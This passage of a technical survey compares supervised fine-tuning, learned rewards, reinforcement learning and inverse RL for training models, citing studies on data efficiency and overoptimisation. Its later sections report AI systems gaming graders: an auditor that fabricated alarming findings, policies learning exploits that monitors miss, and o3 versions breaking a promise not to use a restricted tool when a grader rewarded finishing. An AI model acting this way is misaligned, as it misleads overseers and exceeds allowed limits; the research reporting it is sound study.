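*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) compared SFT with training on a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no questions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from each prompt. GPT-OSS-20B answered the questions about each response, and the share of yes answers was the reward. The SFT version copied responses from GPT-OSS-120B, a model six times the size of the checker.

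Both versions started from Command R7B and were trained only on prompts with explicit requirements, such as a word limit. IFEval tests how well a model meets such requirements, and the other two tests contain mathematics problems.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| MATH500 | 87.6% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 31.8% | 39.3% |

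The lead on IFEval is small. The more useful finding may be that SFT made the model worse at mathematics, which neither version was fine-tuned on. Dash and colleagues attribute this to SFT forcing the model to match another model's outputs, which can overwrite existing skills. Reinforcement learning only has to change whatever affects the reward.

The checklist was essential to this result. When GPT-OSS-20B instead gave a single verdict on each whole response, the trained model scored 80.8% on IFEval, slightly below SFT. GPT-OSS-20B marked only 48% of correct responses as correct when it judged them whole, but it marked 87% of the requirements that a response had met as met when it judged them one at a time. Averaging the verdicts also helps, because the variance of one yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4, while the variance of the average of K independent verdicts is at most 1/(4K).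 The drawback of the checklist is that a response can earn most of the reward while failing one requirement.

The comparison doesn't carry over to projects without access to good models. Training brought no improvement when the untrained Command R7B checked the responses. In the version that gives the paper its name, the model checks its own responses throughout training, and it reached only 77.0% on IFEval even with several safeguards. A program can also check the requirements in IFEval, unlike most of what matters in a poem or a village house.

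### The comparisons side by side

None of these comparisons uses the same amount of compute for SFT as for the other method. This probably made little difference on the RAL tasks, since Bou and colleagues trained SFT until it stopped improving.

| Task | Data supplied | Other information used | Winner | Compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (RAL) | 20,000 products | Judge's prior knowledge | RAL | No; RAL also trained a larger judge |
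| Countdown-Code (RAL) | 15,000 checked solutions | Rules in the judge's prompt | RAL | No; the judge had 32 billion parameters, the generator 1.7 billion |
| SMILES to formula (RAL) | 17,938 formulas | Judge's prior knowledge | SFT | No; SFT won with less |
| Grant abstracts (RAL) | About 20,000 real abstracts | Judge's prior knowledge | RAL, by AI judges; people did not rate SFT | No |
| Countdown, DeepMath and poetry (RARO) | Expert answers | Model's own judgement | RARO | Only among the reinforcement-learning methods, where possible |
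| Answers for adults and children (PARED) | 500 answers from GPT-5.1 | Gemma's quality scores | SFT then PARED, barely ahead of PARED alone | No |
| The same (PARED) | 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1 | Gemma's quality scores | SFT then PARED | No; the winner had two stages of training |
| Bug fixing (VARL) | 22,000 human fixes | Unit tests | VARL, for accuracy with small edits | One pass through the data for each method, but VARL also trained a judge |
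| Stories (VARL) | 25,000 human stories | An AI judge's choices | Training on the AI judge for win rate; VARL for variety | As for bug fixing |
| Explicit instructions (*Soft-SVeRL*) | Prompts; for SFT, also answers from a 120-billion-parameter model | Checklists and a 20-billion-parameter checker | Checklist reward | No |

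## Why learning a reward first can need less data

Training a policy through a learned reward usually works better in practice than fitting it directly to preference comparisons, as DPO does, even though in theory the direct method should work at least as well. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data never adds information about its source. A reward model fitted to a set of comparisons therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The policy's own attempts add none either, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons.

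*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why learning a reward first can need less data. Two familiar explanations don't fit language models well. One is that practice teaches a robot to recover from its mistakes, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The other is that rewards are simpler than policies. That argument usually assumes that developers fit the reward with a simpler model, but for language models the reward model is often the same network as the policy with a different last layer.

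### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first proved that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. Any policy π can serve as a reward model if we score an answer y to a prompt x by its log-probability:

r_π(x, y) = log π(y | x).

They call this a local reward model, because it is a sum of one term per token. A global reward model reads the whole answer and outputs one number. The theorem has three conditions:

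- The global reward models that training can choose from represent exactly the same functions as the local ones.
- Both the reward fitting and the reinforcement learning find the exact optimum.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. There is no reference policy.

The proof is short:

1. Both routes minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same comparisons, over the same set of functions. They therefore find the same function, so the fitted reward is r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x), where π̂ is the policy that direct fitting gives.
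2. Maximising average reward plus entropy is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ P), where P(y | x) is proportional to exp(r̂(x, y)).
3. But exp(r̂(x, y)) is just π̂(y | x), and these probabilities already add up to 1. P is therefore π̂, and reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

Suppose only two summaries are possible, and people prefer A to B 73% of the time. Direct fitting gives A a probability of 73%. Learning a reward first gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, and reinforcement learning turns this difference into a probability of exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1), which is also 73%.

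The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, no matter how few of the possible answers they cover. A second version adds a reference policy and shows that DPO and the full loop give the same result if the policy class contains the best solutions.

### The same data, and still a gap

Swamy and colleagues then ran an experiment that came as close to these conditions as they could manage. They trained Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project. The offline version ran DPO on the comparisons. The online version worked like this:

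1. A reward model trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model, with one extra layer to output a number.
2. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post.
3. The reward model ranked them, and the program paired the highest with the lowest.
4. DPO trained the policy on these new pairs, with the same settings as before.

The two versions differed only in their pairs. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The online version won more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points in the tests that varied the amount of data. Online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO more than a second pass of DPO over the original comparisons did. The online policy scored better on the training objective too, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

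The policy generated its summaries only once per run, so this was a very limited form of reinforcement learning. It still produced a gap where the theorem predicts none, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice. Neither version found an exact optimum, but Swamy argues in a 2026 thesis that this is unlikely to explain the gap, because both used the same loss and settings.

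### What else could explain it

One possible explanation is that feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on old ones. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels for the new answers are only guesses based on the old comparisons. With unlimited computing power, a program could find the best policy for a reward model without sampling any answers, so the samples are unnecessary in principle. A real training run might still benefit from them.

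Redundant samples might, for instance, make the optimisation easier, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original clues already allow only one solution. The researchers tested this by adding posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, but the win rate barely improved. This is evidence against the explanation, although the original prompts may already have supplied most of the help that redundant samples can give.

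The comparisons came from many policies, so another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The researchers replaced these comparisons with pairs of summaries from a single SFT model and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online training from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO, as we would expect when it does little more than relabel similar summaries. But online training still improved the policy already trained with DPO.

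Reward models might also be more accurate on unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared a global reward model, a local one and the one that DPO implies, all built on the same network. The global model was the best at predicting held-out comparisons and DPO's was the worst, even though these comparisons came from the same source as the training data. Their ranking was the same when they were used to pick the best of many new summaries. The advantage on unfamiliar answers may therefore follow from an advantage on familiar ones, and that second advantage still needs an explanation.

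The most serious rival explanation is coverage. In 2024, Song and colleagues proved that offline methods such as DPO need comparisons that cover more of the possible answers than online methods do, because without that coverage they can't keep the policy close to the reference policy. For example, DPO can move the policy far from the reference if the reference gives summaries A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C 1%, and the data compare only A with B.

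| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Runaway | 8.8% | 1.2% | 90% | 3.9 |

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, which is the same in both rows, so both policies get the same loss. An online method samples from the policy, so if the policy nearly always writes C, the method samples C and penalises it.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. In earlier studies, adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO did not fully close the gap. Some offline methods also do well without any reference policy. They also point out that both versions in their experiment used the same form of regularisation. This argument is weaker because the online pairs came from the policy's own summaries and so covered them better than the original comparisons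 did.

### A simple reward narrows the search

One explanation for why learning a reward first can need less data starts from the generation–verification gap. Formally, a task has this gap if the simplest program that recognises a good answer is simpler than the simplest program that produces one. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have a fast program for checking answers but none for finding them.

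Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate why learning a reward first can need less data. A reward model only has to learn that people prefer paths that reach the goal without going through a wall, whereas learning the policy directly requires enough comparisons to determine the best direction in every cell.

Suppose the maze has 400 cells and the agent can move in four directions. There are 4⁴⁰⁰ ways to assign a direction to each cell, so identifying one takes 800 bits. If we know that the reward is for reaching a single cell, but not which one, there are only 400 possible rewards, and identifying one takes less than 9 bits. Given a map, a planner can then work out which directions are best for that reward.

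The same could happen inside a large neural network, even though the reward model and the policy can in theory represent equally many functions and so should need equal amounts of data. Training tends to find simple functions first, and a simple reward can require a complicated policy. When it does, the reward model learns the reward from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning computes the matching policy. Offline training has to learn the complicated policy from the comparisons alone.

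DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy, but it still has to learn from data what the online method can compute. A language model's score for each possible next token has to account for everything that could follow it. Converting those scores into probabilities takes one line of arithmetic, but working them out from a reward means solving the whole reinforcement-learning problem. Swamy describes learning a reward first as a way to use more compute in order to need less data.

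There is some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked its best summary almost as well as reward models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better.

### Tests without a gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when the reward is as complicated as the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

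The first test simplified the policy by asking for two-word summaries. When an answer is a single decision, knowing the reward of each option gives the best policy, and a two-word summary is close to a single decision. GPT-4o supplied the summaries and the comparisons. Online training now improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

They then used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A reward model can reproduce these scores perfectly only by memorising the human summary of every post, and a policy that had memorised them could write them out. Online training did not improve the score. An extra pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

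Both results match the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the comparisons cover the short ones better. A reward model without access to the human summary of a post can't accurately rank new summaries of that post, so there is no reason to expect training on its rankings to help.

If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually determine the whole policy. In the experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the size of the dataset. They conclude that even the full dataset was much too small to determine the policy. They may be right, but in that case the experiments did not test whether the gap vanishes with enough data.

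### Checking without being able to generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Like Swamy and colleagues, they asked why a policy used as a reward model does worse than a global reward model. They proved that a policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, which contradicts a common explanation that it has to learn both.

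A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. DPO's implied reward is λ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how far training has changed an answer's probability. A policy can therefore become a verifier while the total probability of correct answers rises by at most a factor of exp(δ / λ). If δ equals λ, this factor is 2.7, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly can learn to recognise every correct answer while its chance of giving one is still below three in a billion.

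They tested this on round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once, the problem in Leike and colleagues' analogy. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of proposed trips, one valid and one not. Used as a reward model, the trained policy picked the valid trip in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a global reward model. But when it had to generate trips itself, none were valid.

Razin and colleagues offer a different reason why policies are usually worse at ranking answers. Policies depend more on an answer's exact words, so raising the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six models, global reward models were better at ranking paraphrased or translated answers. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for the models, policies did as well or better.

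This weakens one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, because the global model's better predictions may come from how it processes answers rather than from having a simpler function to learn. The case for a separate optimisation stage is less affected. The round-trip policy had learned everything it needed to rank trips but still couldn't produce a valid one, so fitting comparisons well doesn't guarantee a good policy. Reinforcement learning would also have had difficulty here, because there were no valid trips to reinforce.

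### Copying varied solutions or learning from verdicts

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that a verifier is easier to learn than a generator. They compared two ways to improve a language model that can write up to H tokens per problem. The first trains the model to copy n correct solutions from an expert. The second samples n solutions from the model, has someone label them, trains a verifier on the labels and then trains the model to score well on the verifier.

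The reward is 0 at each token until the model reaches the right answer and 1 at every token after that, so faster solutions score higher. The results rest on two properties of the starting model:

- Its correct solutions vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer. The expert's solutions then vary too, because the theory considers only experts that stay fairly close to the starting model.
- It has a reasonable chance, c₀, of writing a solution that beats its own average by a certain margin. Setlur and colleagues call this anti-concentration.

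| Method | Shortfall from the best expert | With H = n = 1,024, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any method that only copies | At least order H / √n in the worst case | 32 |
| Their verifier-based method | At most order H · log(\|R\| / δ) / (c₀ · n) | 1 |

Here |R| is the number of possible reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the shortfall requires four times as many solutions when copying but only twice as many labels with a verifier. Foster and colleagues found the same rate for copying experts who vary. Copying requires learning which of many solution styles the expert uses and how often, while verification only requires recognising good solutions.

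The verifier-based method keeps every reward function that fits the labels well, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. This caution limits the harm from a verifier that is wrong about unfamiliar solutions.

The researchers tested a simpler method, in which a verifier picks the best of several solutions, on competition mathematics with small Llama models. It was about six times as efficient with training data as SFT and eight times as efficient with tokens. The researchers made the SFT examples artificially, by joining several wrong attempts to a right one, but picking the best of several solutions also beat s1, a model that other researchers had trained on solutions from a version of Gemini. About a quarter of the model's correct solutions cleared the required margin, so c₀ is about 0.1 for a problem it solves 40% of the time.

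SFT did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little. It also did better in a synthetic task when the researchers reduced that variety, mainly because the verifier became less accurate.

The theory counts an expert solution and a label as one unit of data each, though a label usually takes less of a person's time. It also assumes that the labels are correct. Judges may disagree on poorly defined tasks, so a verifier's advantage is less certain there, even though the greater variety of good solutions should favour it.

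Robots face a similar problem when objects look alike but behave differently, such as doors that open by pushing or pulling. In Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), *Learn from What We HAVE*, a policy that took its past attempts into account failed to open 20% of objects in simulation. When a simpler policy proposed several actions and a learned verifier used past attempts to choose among them, the failure rate was 2%. If the policy and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, choosing between two proposals raises the success rate from 90% to 97%.

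### From comparisons to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues' experiments test two ways to use comparisons, so they don't show that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than imitation. Swamy and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of SPIN, a 2024 method, makes the same updates as SFT on average. SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. In the simplified version, the term for the model's attempts averages to zero because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. Generating attempts doesn't help by itself in that version, because it learns no separate reward.

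In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to demonstrations. They point out that a mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording or method. To copy the demonstrator, a model has to learn how often the demonstrator uses each solution, but to answer well it only has to learn what counts as correct.

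Their smallest example has two possible rewards. Under one, "no" is the only correct answer to every question. Under the other, "yes" and "no" are both correct. The demonstrator always says "no", which is correct under both. If the policy class contains every policy that is optimal for either reward, the policy that best fits the demonstrations can still say "yes" to new questions. A learner that gives only answers that are correct under both rewards will always say "no" and always be right.

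Their general method works as follows when the demonstrator is always correct:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every reward that accepts it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and remove every reward that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

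The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so step 4 adds no more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never rises. Each mistake doubles the true reward's weight, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ. It can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so M is at most log₂ |R|. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling step, it could make about half a million or more in the worst case.

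This is an advantage for learning a reward from demonstrations, but only in theory so far. Step 2 requires searching every possible answer, which is impossible for a language model. The method also treats a whole answer as one decision, so it leaves out the large amount of practice IRL needs for a robot or a game. If a small policy class does contain the demonstrator, ordinary cloning learns well too.

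The experiments with language models only partly fit the argument. SFT beat RAL at converting SMILES strings to formulas, as we would expect if checking a formula means working it out again. But RAL beat SFT at multiplication, even though checking a product takes nearly as much work as computing it. This is probably because only RAL let the model write out its working.

Whether the reward is simpler than the policy also depends on how much the policy has to cover. In the route-finding example, the reward table was smaller than the policy tables only because drivers had many destinations. For a single destination, the reward table and the policy table would be the same size, and IRL would lose that advantage.

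For building a village house, the reward is probably much simpler than the policy, since it only has to assess the result. For choosing between research proposals, the reward may be no easier to learn than the research itself, since most models in *TASTE* judged proposals little better than chance. A project can look for signs that its reward is simple by training reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons. If a small model predicts held-out judgements as well as a large one, and clearly better than chance, the reward is probably simple enough for learning it first to save data.

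## How each method fails and how the failure shows

A method that needs little data can still train the wrong behaviour, often while the metrics developers track keep improving. In imitation, a model can get better at predicting demonstrations while getting worse at the task. In reward modelling, a policy's predicted reward can keep rising while people like its work less. In inverse reinforcement learning, the inferred reward can fit the recorded demonstrations closely and still be wrong about what the demonstrators wanted.

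### Imitation: learning the wrong cue

A policy trained by imitation can learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of what a driver saw and did. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's braking in the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A second network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on what is in the road, and it drives well.

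Testing the policy on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the brake go together in those too. They stop going together only when the policy takes control. This failure differs from compounding errors, which begin with a small slip, because the policy has learned the wrong rule from the start.

A similar failure can occur in the village house task. A player mostly holds down the same keys from one frame to the next. If players change keys in 5% of frames, a policy that sees the previous action and repeats it will match 95% of their decisions. When the same policy controls the game, it will do nothing, because it begins with no keys pressed.

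De Haan and colleagues measured the effect of adding the previous action to a clone's input in five simulated tasks. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every clone reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but the clones with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clones with the extra information predicted the held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower.

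Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The warning sign is therefore a low error on recordings combined with poor performance in use, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, put it. If performance improves when developers hide an input, that input was probably the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues turned this into a remedy:

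1. Train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset.
2. Run the policies for different subsets and score each attempt.
3. Estimate how much each input helps or harms the score, and keep the helpful ones.

With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, but the last step has to estimate only 30 effects. On the two simplest tasks, tens of attempts were enough to find the right inputs, and a person could judge that number of attempts at a poorly defined task. However, each input must describe a separate aspect of the situation, and the pixels of a picture don't do this. The researchers trained another network to turn pictures into such inputs, which lowered the scores somewhat.

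They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on another, but it didn't work in the Atari games. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting situation to find out which inputs matter, which requires neither scores nor questions. They demonstrated this on two simple control tasks.

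The problem persists in larger models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robot policies that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Asking an expert during training is a more general fix, but it is expensive. More demonstrations may not help, because if one input already contains the answer, the policy can match every demonstration exactly by copying it.

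### Imitation: copying the demonstrators' faults

A clone can also learn the right cues but still reproduce the demonstrators' mistakes. Recordings of a poor Enduro player, for instance, made Ibarz and colleagues' agent worse. Held-out demonstrations contain the same mistakes, so the prediction error falls as the clone learns to repeat those mistakes.

Judges can expose faults the policy has copied from its demonstrations if developers mix some unlabelled demonstrations in with the policy's attempts. If judges criticise both for the same fault, more recordings from the same players won't remove it. Developers can drop or down-weight the bad parts of the demonstrations, as the shirt-folding project SARM did, but only if a person or a learned reward can recognise them.

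### Reward modelling: when the score rises and the work gets worse

A policy trained against a reward model for long enough will learn to exploit its errors, which is called overoptimisation. Measuring this with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked its score from the gold model.

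They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

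Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table uses made-up values for reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and assumes a predicted score of 1.2 · d, since Gao and colleagues found that predicted scores grew roughly in proportion to d.

| d | KL divergence | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
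| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | 9.6 | −0.32 |

The true score peaks at d = 2.7. By d = 8, the predicted score has almost tripled from its value at d = 2.7, but the policy is worse than it was before training.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 with about 147 answers to choose from and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

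One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the reward model picked "A sponge", with a predicted score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a predicted score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. So single questions don't follow the average curve, and the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person.

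### Why the curve turns down, and what moves the peak

Noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, the share of any predicted gain that is real is

variance of the true score / (variance of the true score + variance of the noise).

With equal variances, half the gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it.

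The decline probably comes from answers unlike the ones people judged. If the longer answers in that set were better, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy can then write answers much longer than any the judges saw.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the policy's true score peaked higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

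A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would. This result may depend on the experiment's settings.

Fresh comparisons help more, at least in theory. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, the formula adds β · d · log k to the true score. In the example, one run of d = 4 gives a true score of 1.23, while four runs of d = 1 give 1.00 each, or 4.00 in total. This assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as accurate for the current policy as the first was for the original one. Neither assumption is likely to hold for many rounds.

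DPO and similar methods, which leave out the reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates.

### How far the comparisons can take a policy

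Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, they proved that in a simplified model the improvement is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K should be roughly log(pM), because increasing it further doesn't help.

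If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, then with 10,000 comparisons the logarithm is 5.3 and the limit is 3.3. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the limit is 4.5. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the limit by only slightly more than a third.

To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The square-root-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But they optimised with best-of-n and a related way of reweighting answers, rather than with full reinforcement learning. Again, no people judged the answers.

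The proof also assumes that the pairs are fixed before anyone knows which answers are good. This assumption fails when new comparisons are collected during training, because the answers people see next depend on how far the policy has improved. The slow growth is therefore a reason to collect comparisons in several rounds rather than all at once.

One warning sign is that the predicted reward keeps rising after people's preference for the new policy has levelled off. Developers can catch this by having judges regularly compare the current policy's attempts with those of an earlier version, and by keeping these comparisons out of the training data. Another sign is that the attempts all become alike, as the frozen judge's oyster abstracts did.

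### Remedies on current models

Current models still exploit the judges that score them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation separately, either on how concerning its findings were or on whether it had found a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

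Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to hide, where raising an alarm, which had earned reward before, was wrong. Without these models, the auditor raised too many false alarms. The final version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Penalising the exploits that a monitor detects can backfire, because the policy may learn exploits that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of weights, which developers delete after training. This also prevented some exploits that the monitors had missed. So far they have tested GRAFT only on small models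 with simple monitors, and it depends on the monitor catching at least some exploits.

### Policies that work for the grader

Even a reward without errors can train a policy that does the right thing for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader (whatever scores its work) rewards. This resembles the brake-light problem because the grader's preferences and the developers' intentions usually coincide during training, so the policy can learn to follow either.

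They separated the two by changing a model's beliefs:

1. They wrote documents, such as news articles and papers, stating that the grader rewards one behaviour while users or the developers prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

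rate of the behaviour when the grader supposedly rewards it − rate when the grader supposedly rewards the opposite.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool but later needed it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. That gap of 78 percentage points compares with 16 for an early version, which broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time.

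The gaps are more informative than the rates, because both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training on questions of coding style, while gaps between other authorities changed little. As a check, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

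Telling a model what its grader wants is a less reliable test, since the model may recognise it as a test. The behaviour may also be hard to train away, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns the same reward as one with the intended aim.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, has since set out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a rare tendency to seek reward can dominate by the end of training if tasks are varied enough.

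Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward in all 100,000, as can a general strategy of guessing what the grader wants. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each special trick can earn reward in only 100, while the general strategy can still earn it in all 100,000. Varied training is the usual way to stop a policy from relying on narrow cues, but it may also encourage the policy to guess what the grader wants.

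In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Both experiments concerned training with verifiable rewards, so they don't show how often reward-seeking arises when the reward comes from human comparisons.

### IRL: a wrong idea of how people choose

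IRL has to make an assumption about how demonstrators turn their aims into actions. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this in an AI Alignment Forum essay with the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day.

In a simulation, two IRL programs inferred a woman's preferences from her daily choices between working on a paper and relaxing. One assumed that she always chose the best option apart from random slips. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished the paper after all, the program attributed the whole pattern to random slips, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The other program allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high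 probability to her not caring about the paper.

Someone can care about a task and still put it off. Suppose Alice loses 1 point by doing the work for a paper and gains 4.4 points three days later. Any gain or loss D days away feels to her like only 1 / (1 + D) of its full value, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Working today feels worth 4.4 / 4 − 1 = 0.1. Working tomorrow feels worth 4.4 / 5 − 1 / 2 = 0.38, so she waits. The comparison is the same every day until the last, when she can no longer put the work off. A program that models her as rational infers from the first day's delay that the paper is worth less than 1 point to her.

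Accurate predictions are weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A program that infers that the person loves boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, while one that correctly infers the goal but makes a few small errors could score lower. Bad predictions at the few decisions that matter most, or in situations unlike the recordings, are a better sign that the reward is wrong.

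### Which errors IRL can tolerate

*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how wrong the assumption can be before the reward becomes misleading. It counts a reward as close enough if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

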